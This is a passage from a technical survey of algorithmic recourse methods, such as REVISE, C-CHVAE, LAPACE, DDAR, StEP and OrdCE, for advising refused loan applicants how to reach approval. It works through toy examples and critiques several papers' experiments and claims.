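Valero-Leal and colleagues also used BayesACE to suggest how US counties could improve their environmental quality. They took their data from the Environmental Protection Agency, which combines measures of air, water, land, infrastructure and social conditions into one index. They divided the counties into seven categories and looked for paths that would move a county up two categories.

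As before, BayesACE's paths had lower density-weighted length than FACE's at penalties of 3 and 5, but higher at 10 and 15. BayesACE's proposal for Los Angeles was mainly better water and infrastructure, and it included a fall of 1.9 in the social index, which includes measures of housing. FACE's proposal included a rise of 0.6 in that index. Valero-Leal and colleagues concluded that FACE's proposal might be unrealistic, because BayesACE's path scored better.

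This conclusion is too strong. A better score means that the path stays closer to combinations of values that are common among counties. A county can't use the score to predict whether cleaning up its water would harm housing, because that is a question about causes. The arrows in the network don't show this either, because the researchers required them to run from the overall index to the five separate ones, although the agency calculates the overall index from those five. The study is more useful as a warning. If places with a better environment tend to have worse housing conditions, a planner should check for that side effect before acting.

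### Searching in a latent space

Most latent-space methods for recourse use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a person's features x into a shorter list of numbers z, called a code. The decoder turns a code back into a full set of features. Training optimizes for accurate reconstruction and pushes the codes to fill a simple, compact region, so that nearby codes decode to similar people. If a person's training and income usually rise together, one coordinate of the code might control both.

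REVISE, from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, applies a version of the 2017 formula in this space. It looks for the code z that solves

min over z: loss(f(G(z)), approve) + λ · c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder, f is the lender's model and c is the distance from the person's current features. REVISE encodes the person, moves the code a little in the direction that reduces this total, and repeats until the model approves the decoded features. It needs to be able to calculate gradients through the lender's model.

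In one test on credit data, the aim was to change a prediction that a client would default. These are some of the values REVISE returned for a neural network:

| Feature | Client now | REVISE |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bill in the last six months | 2,240 | 1,549 |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,060 |
| Most recent payment | 80 | 0 |
| Months overdue | 12 | 0.4 |

The largest bill is now smaller than the most recent one, which is impossible. The advice for avoiding a predicted default also includes paying nothing and erasing most of a payment history that has already happened. The decoder had learned roughly which values go together, but not the exact rules that link them. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction between the bills and suggest searching in the original features with explicit constraints.

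*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) presents C-CHVAE, a method that doesn't need gradients. It draws random codes from a thin shell around the person's code, decodes them and runs the lender's model on each result. If none is approved, C-CHVAE moves to a larger shell. Otherwise, it returns the approved candidate whose code is closest to the person's. The encoder and decoder receive the fixed features as separate inputs, so the search changes only the other features and looks for values that suit someone with those fixed features.

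One test of C-CHVAE closely resembles the choice between B and D. Pawelczyk and colleagues generated three clusters of points and used a model that approves anyone whose second feature is above 6. For people in the lower right cluster, two earlier methods changed only the second feature, which put their end points in the empty upper right corner. Most of C-CHVAE's end points were in dense regions. On two credit datasets, its end points were also less often outliers and better connected to correctly approved cases. However, people had to make larger changes, measured in percentiles, to reach them.

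### Why a straight latent line can mislead

Once the builder has a code for the applicant and one for a good end point, it is tempting to draw a straight line between them and decode points along it. Even if every decoded point is plausible, the steps can be very uneven. Suppose a toy latent space has one coordinate, and the decoder turns 0 into A, 0.6 into P, 0.8 into Q and 1 into D, with straight lines in between. Five equal latent steps give:

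| Latent step | Decoded step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A to (1.33, 1) | 0.33 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | (1.33, 1) to (1.67, 1) | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | (1.67, 1) to P | 0.33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | P to Q | 1.41 |
| 0.8 to 1 | Q to D | 1 |

The fourth step is more than four times as long as the first, but an applicant who saw five equally spaced stops might expect each step to take about the same effort.

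With two or more latent coordinates, the line can also cross a region that contains no codes from real people. The decoder still returns a profile for every point there, but training gave it no information about what those profiles should be.

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, address both problems by measuring a latent move by its effect on the decoded features. Their decoder returns an average profile μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) for each code. For every position in latent space, they calculate the matrix

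M(z) = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

Each J lists how fast the decoder's outputs change with each latent coordinate. The length of a very small move dz is √(dzᵀ M dz). M is the metric "pulled back" through the decoder, and the shortest curves under it are called geodesics.

If we ignore the uncertainty in the toy case, M is 2.78 between A and P, 50 between P and Q, and 25 between Q and D. A latent move of 0.2 is therefore 0.33 long in the first stretch and 1.41 long in the second, which matches the decoded lengths. A builder could use these lengths to space the stops evenly.

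The uncertainty term keeps curves away from gaps because the decoder's σ is small near the codes of real people and rises away from them. If σ for one feature rises from 0.1 to 5 in the middle of a gap and then falls back to 0.1, crossing the gap adds at least 4.9 + 4.9 = 9.8 to the curve's length, so a detour is usually shorter. This added length depends on how high σ rises rather than how wide the gap is, so if σ levels off at a low value, the term adds little length even across a wide gap.

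Pegios and colleagues use the metric to steer a gradient search like that of REVISE, rather than solving for the geodesics. They multiply the gradient by the inverse of M before each move. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and M has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so that movement along the second coordinate counts as longer. The adjusted direction is (1, 0.01), and the search moves almost entirely along the first coordinate. They then rescale every move to the same latent length, so the metric changes the direction of the search but doesn't even out its steps. In the toy space with one coordinate, it would have no effect.

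The first test used a curved surface with a hole in the middle. An ordinary gradient search in the latent space crossed the hole, while the adjusted search went around it. A search in the latent space of a normalizing flow also crossed the hole, because the flow had represented the hole poorly. This problem can also affect DAACE, since a flow that assigns too much density to a gap makes a route through it look acceptable.

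Pegios and colleagues then used two datasets about income and credit. These are the results after 100 moves with no added penalty for distance from the person. The last method also includes the lender's model in the metric, so moves near the decision boundary count as longer.

| Data | Search | Average distance from end point to nearest record | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.33 | 99% |
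| Adult | Adjusted for the decoder | 0.06 | 96% |
| Adult | Adjusted for decoder and classifier | 0.07 | 95% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary | 0.026 | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Adjusted for the decoder | 0.021 | 92% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Adjusted for decoder and classifier | 0.020 | 90% |

"Approved" here means the prediction changed to the target class. The benefit was large on Adult and small on the credit data, where the ordinary search already stayed close to real records. The adjusted searches were also slower. After 50 moves on Adult, only about 70% of people had a changed prediction.

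### An optimiser's trace is not a plan

A gradient search passes through dozens of decoded states on its way to approval. These states record how the optimiser worked and make a poor list of steps for a person to follow. If the builder halves the size of each move, the list gets about twice as long, although nothing about the person has changed. The optimiser can also change every feature slightly at each move, while people usually do one or two things at a time. It may overshoot and come back, which takes a computer almost no time but could take an applicant a year.

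Joshi and colleagues say that REVISE doesn't provide an order for the changes. C-CHVAE gives even less basis for a path, because its candidates are separate random draws. Pegios and colleagues do treat the trajectory as part of the result, and they measured its distance from the data during the search. Their measurements are evidence that the states are plausible, but they didn't check whether a person could move from one state to the next.

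To turn a trace into a path, a builder would have to choose stops far enough apart to correspond to real actions, check each step against A(x), and check that the person could stay at each stop for a while. These checks may well fail, but the trace is still useful for finding an end point.

### Methods that return a whole path

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAPACE, a method designed to return a path. LAPACE trains an autoencoder that arranges each class into several clusters of codes. It then draws a straight line from the person's code to the centre of each favourable cluster and decodes points along each line. Everyone's paths end at the same few profiles, so small errors in a person's data can't change the end points. The experiments used five clusters per class,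 so every refused applicant got the same five end points. An applicant whose circumstances fit none of them would have to stop earlier on a path, where approval is less secure.

LAPACE can also enforce rules at every stop. If a decoded stop breaks a rule, the method adjusts the stop's code until the rule holds or the attempts run out. Each rule, such as "training must be at least 1", applies to one stop on its own, so training can still rise to 3 and then fall back to 2.

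On two datasets with only continuous features, the average local outlier factor stayed near 1 along the whole path. Jiang and colleagues also tested five random constraints per person. LAPACE succeeded for everyone, while two ways of building paths from FACE's end points succeeded for 74% to 100% of people. But a path passed if at least one approved point on it met all the constraints, so passing is little evidence about the points before that one. LAPACE also scored 100% when the researchers overwrote the values that broke the constraints, so the test doesn't show that correcting them gradually helps.

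A more direct approach is to learn how people move between states. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) train a diffusion model on histories of people's states. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by gradually removing the noise. Their model, DDAR, takes a person's state this year and generates a likely state for next year, while steering the result towards approval. Repeating this year by year gives a path of several years. Each step for the person is one year, not one of the thousands of small noise-removing operations used to generate it.

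DDAR assigns lower costs to likelier changes, with each cost proportional to −log p(next state | current state). Suppose that each year 20% of people at A move to P, 30% of those at P move to Q, and 25% of those at Q move to D, while only 0.1% of people at A move straight to B. The path to D has a total cost of 1.61 + 1.20 + 1.39 = 4.20, and the jump to B has a cost of 6.91. Unlike density, these probabilities depend on where a person starts and the direction of the change, but they don't show whether the change is desirable or voluntary. If many people at some state lose their jobs each year, DDAR would treat losing a job as a low-cost step.

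Madaan and Bedathur tested DDAR on two synthetic datasets and an extended version of Adult with simulated histories. On the synthetic loan data, its recommendations had an average cost of 1.25, compared with 68.5 for the next best method. Much of the gap is hard to interpret because the printed cost function adds 100 whenever a person's age fails to rise. In a printed example, DiCE and the 2017 formula both leave the applicant at 29, so each would incur the extra 100 no matter how easy its other changes were. DDAR's recommendation has her turn 30, which adds 1, and amounts to staying in the same job for another year and saving money.

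In the same example, FACE changed the applicant's race and sex, while DDAR left both alone. This shows that a model can learn from histories which features stay fixed. FACE would also have left them alone if it had been given rules against changing them, so the example isn't a fair criticism of it. A more worrying example for DDAR is a ten-year path that ends with a bank balance of −350,000 and a credit score of 300, the same score the person started with, yet the decision model approves. The nudges towards approval may have exploited a weakness in that model instead of finding a real improvement. Madaan and Bedathur leave user-set constraints to future work.

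Other recent generative methods constrain the path less. *FlowCF* (2026) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, which trains a network to carry points from one distribution to another. *FlowCF* moves a person's data between classes in a single step. *CounterFlow*, which works on images, requires a minimum density only at the end point. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) changes features one after another and blocks changes to fixed ones, so its output looks more like a plan. But it never changes the same feature twice, so it could not produce the toy applicant's path from P to D, which needs two separate rises in income.

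### How learned models fail

According to *Recourse Bench*, a framework for comparing recourse methods (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), the quality of the learned representation and the difficulty of decoding discrete features are the main limits of latent-space methods. Both can cause problems that a high approval rate would hide.

Categorical features often cause problems. LAPACE's decoder gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the software rounds each score separately. If the scores are 0.4 for owning a home, 0.35 for renting and 0.25 for neither, all three round to 0 and the person belongs to no category. Choosing the category with the highest score fixes this, but the path may then switch abruptly from renting to owning between two stops. Jiang and colleagues measured a broader loss of information by training classifiers on data from their autoencoder and testing them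 on real data. When all features were continuous, these classifiers were less than 3 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on real data. On the Adult dataset, where seven of the 13 features are categorical, they were about 13 points less accurate.

Fixed features can also change, because decoders rarely reproduce a person's features exactly. In the credit data that Pegios and colleagues used, age was the only fixed feature, and the average number of violations per person was between 0.96 and 0.99. Nearly every counterfactual therefore changed the person's age, whichever search produced it. On Adult, the adjusted searches changed about six features per person. Adult has six continuous features, including age and the survey weight, so the decoder was probably altering all of them a little. LAPACE has a related problem at the start of its paths. The first decoded point is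 a reconstruction of the person, so any difference between the reconstruction and the person's actual features is an extra step that the path doesn't show.

If the builder restores the original age after decoding, the rest of the profile may still depend on the altered age, so the builder has to run the lender's model again and recheck the density. C-CHVAE avoids this by treating fixed features as separate inputs, but this works only if the builder has listed the right features. In another test of REVISE, on medical data about twins, Joshi and colleagues fixed only the child's sex and birth month. One recommendation cut the mother's number of previous births from eight to one. They acknowledge that the recommendations for this dataset are not practical.

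A model can represent a small group badly with little effect on its average error. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the records, and the decoder turns each member into a typical member of the majority, with an error of 1 per person. This raises the average error over all records by only 0.02, so training may not correct it. With only five clusters for all approved people, the group may also lack a destination of its own. A builder should therefore measure reconstruction errors separately for each group, and check whether its members' paths lead to states that people like them occupy.

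Invented states in gaps in the data are harder to detect, because the model that produced them may also rate them as plausible. Scoring every stop with a separate density estimate and finding its nearest real records can help. A stop far from every record may still be possible, but someone who knows the applicant's circumstances should review it before the applicant receives it as advice.

### Choosing an end point separately

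A builder can also use a learned model only to choose destinations, and leave the route to another method. The recourse distributions of Sabu and colleagues suit this purpose. They start with p⁺, a probability distribution fitted to people with favourable outcomes, and reweight it for each applicant:

new probability of x ∝ p⁺(x) · exp(−δ × total change − ν × number of features changed)

Here δ and ν set how strongly the distribution favours small changes and few changes. Sabu and colleagues represent p⁺ as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that allows exact calculations, so they can reweight it for a new applicant without retraining it.

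Suppose D is 50 times as probable as B among approved people. Reaching B takes a total change of 2 in one feature, and reaching D takes a total change of 4 across two. The new odds of D against B are 50 × exp(−2δ − ν). With δ = 1 and ν = 1, D is still about 2.5 times as probable as B. Once 2δ + ν exceeds ln(50), or about 3.9, B becomes the more probable end point. A builder who penalizes changes too heavily will therefore get the sparse counterfactual again, even from a model designed to produce plausible ones.

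Sabu and colleagues draw many candidates, cluster the valid, permitted ones, and return the most central candidate from each cluster. The number of clusters depends on the applicant, so someone with only one realistic kind of option doesn't get several minor variations of it.

None of this accounts for the route, so it is better to pass several destinations to a path search such as FACE or DAACE and compare the routes it finds. In the toy case, if the distribution returned both B and D, a search that enforced the step rule would keep only D.

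## Giving one direction at a time

The methods described so far compute a whole route before the applicant acts. Stepwise Explainable Paths, or StEP, gives her only the next direction, then computes a new one from wherever she ends up. Hamer, Perello and colleagues presented it in *Simple Steps to Success* (2023, revised 2024). StEP needs the lender's records and the model's decisions, but no knowledge of how the model works.

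### How StEP chooses a direction

1. Divide the records into k clusters of similar cases.
2. For each cluster, add up the differences between the applicant and every approved case, giving nearer cases more weight.
3. Offer her the k directions that result.
4. When she returns, run the model on her new features. If it still refuses her, go back to step 2.

In symbols, the direction from x towards one cluster is

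d = Σ α(‖x′ − x‖) · (x′ − x)

where the sum covers the approved cases x′ in that cluster and α is the weight for a given distance. Suppose B and D are the only approved records and the weight is 1/distance². From A, before any clustering, we get:

| Approved case | Difference from A | Distance squared | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | (0, 0.5) |
| D | (2, 2) | 8 | (0.25, 0.25) |
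| Sum | | | (0.25, 0.75) |

If the applicant followed the sum, she would raise her income by 3 for every unit of training she added. A straight line in that direction would reach approval at about (1.67, 3), between B and D, where there are no records. StEP uses clusters to avoid this. With B and D in separate clusters, she can choose between raising only her income and raising both features equally.

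Without clusters, recomputing the advice doesn't solve the problem. Steps of length 1, as used in the experiments, would take the applicant to (1.32, 1.95) and then to (1.46, 2.94), just short of approval. B is now so close that it dominates the sum, and following the third direction would reduce her training by almost a full unit for 0.2 more income. A rule that training cannot fall would prevent this.

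A path towards a cluster can still include a step that isn't feasible. StEP ignores P and Q because the model rejects applicants there, so its path towards D is a straight line through (1.71, 1.71) and (2.41, 2.41). The first step raises the applicant's income while her training is only 1, which breaks the step rule. Hamer and colleagues held some features fixed and allowed education only to increase, but a rule that ties income to training would need a separate check at every step.

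A sum can also point into a gap within a single cluster. Sabu and colleagues avoid this by using each cluster's most central candidate as the end point.

### Six axioms and one formula

Hamer and colleagues justify the formula with six axioms, or properties that they think any reasonable direction should have:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shift invariance | Adding the same amounts to everyone's features, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the direction unchanged |
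| Rotation and reflection faithfulness | Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the direction in the same way |
| Continuity | A small change in the data causes only a small change in the direction |
| Data manifold symmetry | Two models that agree on every record give the same direction |
| Negative classification indifference | Removing a refused case has no effect |
| Positive classification monotonicity | Adding an approved case with more of a feature than the applicant never lowers the recommended change in that feature, and adding one with less never raises it |

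The last axiom makes sense only for features with an order, such as income or level of education. It doesn't apply easily to occupation.

The axioms adapt *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017), which measures how much each feature influenced a decision. Its formula points towards cases with the same decision and away from cases with the opposite one. Adapted to recourse, it would point towards approved people and away from refused ones. In the toy case, P would then contribute (−1, 0) and Q (−0.4, −0.2), changing the sum to (−1.15, 0.55). The applicant would be told to lose training, because the people who have trained but don't yet earn enough are all refused. StEP avoids this by ignoring refused cases, but it therefore cannot use them to identify which intermediate states are common.

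The proof that only this formula satisfies the axioms adds approved cases one at a time. With no approved cases, the direction must be zero, because rotating an empty dataset changes nothing and zero is the only direction that stays the same under every rotation. Adding a case y can change the direction only by a non-negative multiple of y − x. If the change pointed any other way, we could rotate the axes so that y had a higher first feature than x but the change was negative in that feature, which monotonicity forbids. Shifting and rotating can turn any pair of points into any other pair the same distance apart, so with one approved case the multiple depends only on the distance between x and y, which gives the weight α.

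The toy case shows how the proof continues. B alone gives (0, 0.5), and including D can only add a multiple of (2, 2), so the answer lies on the line (0, 0.5) + a(2, 2). D alone gives (0.25, 0.25), so the answer also lies on the line (0.25, 0.25) + b(0, 2). These lines meet only at (0.25, 0.75), which is the sum of the two separate results. The same argument works for larger datasets. If the approved cases all lie on one line through x, the proof moves them slightly and uses continuity.

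The builder still has to choose the weight function, the clusters and the distance measure. The choice of weight can change the advice a good deal:

| Weight | Sum from A | Income per unit of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 2 |
| 1/distance | (0.71, 1.71) | 2.41 |
| 1/distance² | (0.25, 0.75) | 3 |
| 1/distance⁴ | (0.03, 0.16) | 5 |

Sliwinski and colleagues explain that a constant weight gives distant cases more influence, 1/distance gives all cases the same influence, and 1/distance² favours nearer ones. Higher powers of 1/distance turn the applicant further towards B.

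The axioms apply to each cluster only after the builder has fixed its members. One new record can change how the software divides the data, so the advice can change abruptly even though the formula for each cluster is continuous.

### Units still matter

Changing the units of one feature, such as income from dollars to cents, stretches the data along one axis. Shifts and rotations don't stretch the data, so the shift and rotation axioms don't make the advice independent of units, contrary to what Hamer and colleagues say.

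If the lender records income in units a tenth as large, A becomes (1, 10), B becomes (1, 30) and D becomes (3, 30). The weighted differences are (0, 0.05) and about (0.005, 0.0495). Converted back to the original units, their sum gives a recommended direction of about 2 units of income per unit of training instead of 3.

The printed rotation axiom is also confusing because it covers every matrix with a determinant of 1 or −1, including one that doubles one feature and halves another. Sliwinski and colleagues define it the same way. Taken literally, the axiom would rule out every weight except a constant, which gives the most influence to the people least like the applicant.

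In the experiments, Hamer and colleagues subtracted each continuous feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units, but the advice then depends on how much each feature varies in the lender's data.

### What the privacy proof covers

In their work on privacy attacks, Pawelczyk and colleagues called for recourse methods with differential privacy. StEP can provide it under certain conditions, by limiting how much one record can change the direction and adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size. An approved case at distance z contributes a vector of length z × α(z), which is at most C if α(z) is at most C/z.

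The weight 1/distance² doesn't meet this condition at short range. A record at distance z contributes a vector of length 1/z, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. In their experiments, Hamer and colleagues capped the weight at 4 for distances below 0.5. The longest possible contribution is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the capped weight satisfies the condition with C = 2.

The privacy proof assumes no clustering, but the main experiments used three clusters. Adding one record can move many others between clusters, which can change a direction by much more than C. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version of StEP that performed well. With a single cluster and no privacy noise, StEP succeeded for only 23% to 35% of people on the Adult dataset.

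The proof also holds the lender's model fixed. If the lender trained the model on the same records, removing one record could change the model's decisions on many others. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) allows for this with a method for logistic regression that adds noise to the predicted probability before computing the recourse. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the average noise is as large as the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, so the advice may be of little use.

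StEP's noise can also be large. The printed formula makes its standard deviation proportional to C², but the standard result uses C, so the printed formula adds too little noise when C is below 1. With C = 2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 (a small allowance for the guarantee to fail), the standard result requires a standard deviation of about 19 for each feature. That much noise would overwhelm the toy direction, which has a length of 0.79, but might be acceptable in a sum over thousands of approved cases.

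Each new direction also uses up some privacy. Hamer and colleagues cite a simple rule under which k directions use up k times as much privacy as one. They apply the rule to several directions offered together, but it also applies to repeated advice, and to advice for different applicants based on the same records.

### How StEP compared with other methods

Hamer and colleagues compared StEP with DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE on three datasets and three types of model. They asked each method for three paths per refused person, allowed up to 50 rounds and counted a path as successful only if the model was at least 70% confident in the favourable decision. The table gives the share of people with at least one successful path, except in the fourth column, which gives the share of StEP's paths that succeeded.

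| Dataset | Model | StEP: people | StEP: paths | DiCE | FACE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Default | Logistic regression | 100% | 91% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Credit Card Default | Random forest | 100% | 84% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Credit Card Default | Neural network | 100% | 100% | 99% | 45% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 98% | 70% | 99% | 98% | 6% |
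| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 100% | 74% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Neural network | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 100% | 54% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Adult | Random forest | 89% | 47% | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Adult | Neural network | 100% | 56% | 100% | 64% | 99% |

StEP found a path for nearly everyone, but on the Adult dataset, about half of the paths it offered failed. An applicant who picks one of three directions doesn't know which will lead to approval. DiCE succeeded slightly more often, but its end points were 1.5 to 18 times as far from the person as StEP's.

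FACE had a harder task than StEP because each point on its paths had to be a real record within 3 units of the last, whereas StEP's points could be anywhere. Hamer and colleagues first considered a limit of 1, to match StEP's step size, but FACE then found very few paths. Even with a limit of 3, its paths on Give Me Some Credit were almost all single jumps. FACE's results depend heavily on such settings. In a benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, which doesn't include StEP, FACE succeeded for 84% to 96% of people on COMPAS and a credit dataset, and C-CHVAE succeeded for everyone.

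Hamer and colleagues attribute C-CHVAE's 6% to the ages of the people the logistic regression model approved. C-CHVAE looks for values that suit a person's fixed features, which here included age. Only 8% of the approved training cases were aged 59 or under, so for younger people it mostly generated candidates below 70% confidence. This explanation is plausible, and the same imbalance affected StEP. One of its three clusters consisted of older people, and StEP consistently failed to find a path to it for anyone under 59.

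Clustering had a large effect on StEP's success rate. On Adult, moving from one cluster to two raised it from 24% to 100% with logistic regression, from 23% to 89% with a random forest and from 35% to 100% with a neural network. Assigning records at random to between two and six clusters gave success rates of only 23% to 37%. Hamer and colleagues describe StEP as robust to the number of clusters, which is fair for two or more clusters on Adult, but not for one.

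More clusters can also lead people to unusual end points. On Give Me Some Credit with logistic regression, the average distance to the end point rose from 2.4 with one cluster to 15.3 with three. One of the three clusters contained several outliers, which raised the average and made the options look more diverse. Hamer and colleagues suggest removing outliers, or ignoring any cluster whose paths are much longer than the rest.

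### When people don't follow the direction exactly

Recomputing the advice should help people who stray from it. To test this, Hamer and colleagues added random errors to the continuous features at every step. The size of the error was 10%, 30% or 50% of the length of the recommended change.

Success rates hardly changed on Credit Card Default and Adult. On Give Me Some Credit, the largest errors lowered the success rate from 100% to 95% with a neural network but raised it from 70% to 92% with logistic regression. Hamer and colleagues suggest that the errors helped people get out of places where the advice was stuck. The advice can get stuck when approved cases lie on opposite sides of the applicant, because their contributions cancel out and leave her with no direction.

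The errors often made paths longer. On Credit Card Default with logistic regression, the average number of steps rose from 7.4 to 8.9. The test assumed errors were equally likely in every direction, but people who fall short of a plan usually do so in a predictable way, such as getting a smaller raise than they hoped for.

### No test of the states in between

Hamer and colleagues describe StEP as offering steps along the data manifold, but their experiments don't test this. The appendices report path length, the number of steps and how far apart the end points are, but not the density at the intermediate states or how far those states are from real records. Using approved cases to set the direction doesn't ensure that the path stays near real records, as the straight line from A to D shows. A builder who uses StEP should score each proposed state with one of the density measures described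 earlier before offering the direction.

### A flexible plan with no known end

With repeated advice, the lender doesn't need to know how hard each change would be for the applicant, because she can choose a direction and decide how far to go. If she gets a smaller raise than planned, the next direction starts from her actual income. StEP also takes little computation, since the time for each round grows only in proportion to the number of records.

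But the applicant has to start without knowing how long the process will take or what it will cost. FACE's path to D has three steps, so she can see the course, the new job and the raise before paying for anything. With StEP, she learns only that she should increase training and income by equal amounts. Across the nine combinations of dataset and model, StEP's paths averaged between 2.7 and 15.9 steps. If each step took six months, those averages would range from 16 months to almost eight years. None of the six axioms guarantees that the process will end, and in Zhou's examples, advice based only on the current state keeps people moving back and forth forever.

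A recourse method can also plan each step with later ones in mind. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-Box Models*, generate sequences of changes using stochastic control, a branch of mathematics for choosing actions when their results are partly random. Their method can choose a first step that brings no immediate benefit but makes later steps easier, such as taking a course before looking for a better job.

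A lender that prefers StEP can still give the applicant a forecast. It can simulate the whole process in advance, as the experiments did, with different errors in each run, and tell her the likely range of steps and total changes. If many of the simulated paths never reach approval, it can warn her before she starts. It can also update the forecast whenever she returns.

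## Choosing the order of actions and allowing for their effects

Planning ahead matters most when one change affects the next. A better job may require a certificate, and training may increase a person's income even if she never asks for a raise. The same changes can therefore be harder to make in one order than in another, and some orders may be impossible. Methods that add up the changes in each feature give every order the same total.

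### Actions with preconditions, effects and costs

To compare orders, a builder can describe each action by its preconditions (what must be true before the person can take it), its effects on the features, and its cost in her current state. Suppose the toy applicant has three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a course | training is 1 | training +1 | 1 |
| Start a trainee job | training is 2 | training +1, income +1 | 2 |
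| Get a raise | training is at least 2 | income +1 | 4 − training |

There are six ways to order these actions. Four of them start with the job or the raise, which she can't get while her training is 1. The other two both take her to D:

| Order | States | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Course, trainee job, raise | A, P, Q, D | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Course, raise, trainee job | A, P, (2, 2), D | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |

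The raise costs 2 at P but only 1 at Q, where she has more training. She could also get approval at (2, 3) by taking the course and then getting two raises, for a total cost of 5.

The list of effects must include unwelcome ones, such as the new job that resets length of employment in the example from Barocas and colleagues. Belle's *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses a formal logic in which every changeable fact has a rule listing the actions that alter it. Actions not listed leave the fact unchanged. The logic also separates what is true from what the planner knows, so a plan can include an action that only gathers information, such as asking an employer whether it accepts a certificate. Belle defines such plans but doesn't test an algorithm.

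Comparing only a person's starting and final states can miss useful actions that are later reversed. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (Naumann and Ntoutsi, 2021) gives the example of a 19-year-old who cuts her working hours, gets a degree by the age of 23, changes jobs and then goes back to her old hours. The comparison would not show the cut in hours or the return to them, because her hours are the same at the start and the end.

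### Searching for a sequence of actions

Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019), in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, treat a plan as a short program that a person carries out. The system's builder lists the possible actions, such as "get a guarantor" (only for people who don't have one) or "add education" (which also raises age). Many actions include an amount, such as how much to borrow, so the method must choose both the sequence and the amounts.

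It starts with an empty plan and adds one action at a time. For each sequence, an optimiser looks for the amounts that minimise

c × max(0, refusal score − approval score) + total cost + penalties for broken preconditions

where the two scores come from the lender's neural network and c sets the importance of getting approval. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this from a technique for attacking image classifiers, which looks for a small change to a picture that makes the network misclassify it.

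The optimiser needs smooth functions, so a precondition such as "x > limit" is replaced by the penalty τ · exp(−τ′(x − limit)), which is very large below the limit and shrinks quickly above it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set τ and τ′ to 1,000 divided by the feature's range. If training ranges from 1 to 3, both are 500, and a limit of 2 adds a penalty of 500 at P, where training is exactly 2. That would rule out the plan, which otherwise costs only 4. Setting the limit at 1.9 reduces the penalty at P to almost nothing.

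Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on three datasets, with 100 refused people from each and plans of up to four actions. It found a plan for all 100 people in the German credit data, 90 in Adult and 62 in mortgage data from Fannie Mae. The others may still have recourse that the search missed. Each sequence of actions took about 15 seconds to search, and the seven actions for German credit can form 2,800 sequences of up to four actions. Trying them one after another would take nearly 12 hours, though the researchers ran them in parallel.

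They also tried to speed up the search by starting with actions that change the features the model is most sensitive to. This sometimes helped when the best plan was long, but trying the shortest plans first usually worked better when the best plan had only one or two actions. In the toy case, sensitivity would be a poor guide. Training doesn't affect the model's output, so the course would rank last even though every plan has to start with it.

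One of the mortgage plans was to raise the credit score by 17 points, shorten the loan by 43 months and increase the interest rate by 0.621. A borrower can negotiate the loan's length and interest rate, but the plan doesn't specify an action that would raise the credit score.

#### Ordering by mixed-integer optimisation

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, start from a table of how strongly each feature affects the others. Their method, OrdCE, calculates the effort at each step as

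effort = desired change in the feature − the part that earlier steps have already caused

Suppose each unit of training raises the toy applicant's income by 0.5, and she wants to reach D, which is 2 units higher in both features. Training first takes an effort of 2 and raises her income by 1, so she needs only 1 more unit of income, for a total effort of 3. If she raises her income first, each change takes an effort of 2, for a total of 4.

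This difference depends on OrdCE's assumption that later steps don't affect a feature once the person has changed it. Under that assumption, training after a raise adds nothing to her income. If training instead added to whatever she already earned, she could get a raise of 1 first and gain the other unit from training. Both orders would then take an effort of 3.

The same assumption can produce a plan that fails in one of Kanamori and colleagues' own examples. A synthetic loan applicant needs to improve her health by 3, work 1 more hour per day and earn 4 more. Each extra hour of work raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. OrdCE selects the plan that improves health first because that step then takes an effort of 3, compared with 3.5 if she starts working longer hours first. But the longer hours would still lower her health by 0.5 afterwards, leaving an improvement of 2.5 instead of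 the 3 she needs. Approval depends on income and health, so the plan that takes less effort could end in a refusal.

OrdCE adds the total effort to an ordinary measure of distance, and a solver chooses the changes and their order together. OrdCE can change each feature only once, so it could not return the path through P and Q, where training and income each rise twice. If two features don't affect each other, it can show the person that the order of changing them doesn't matter.

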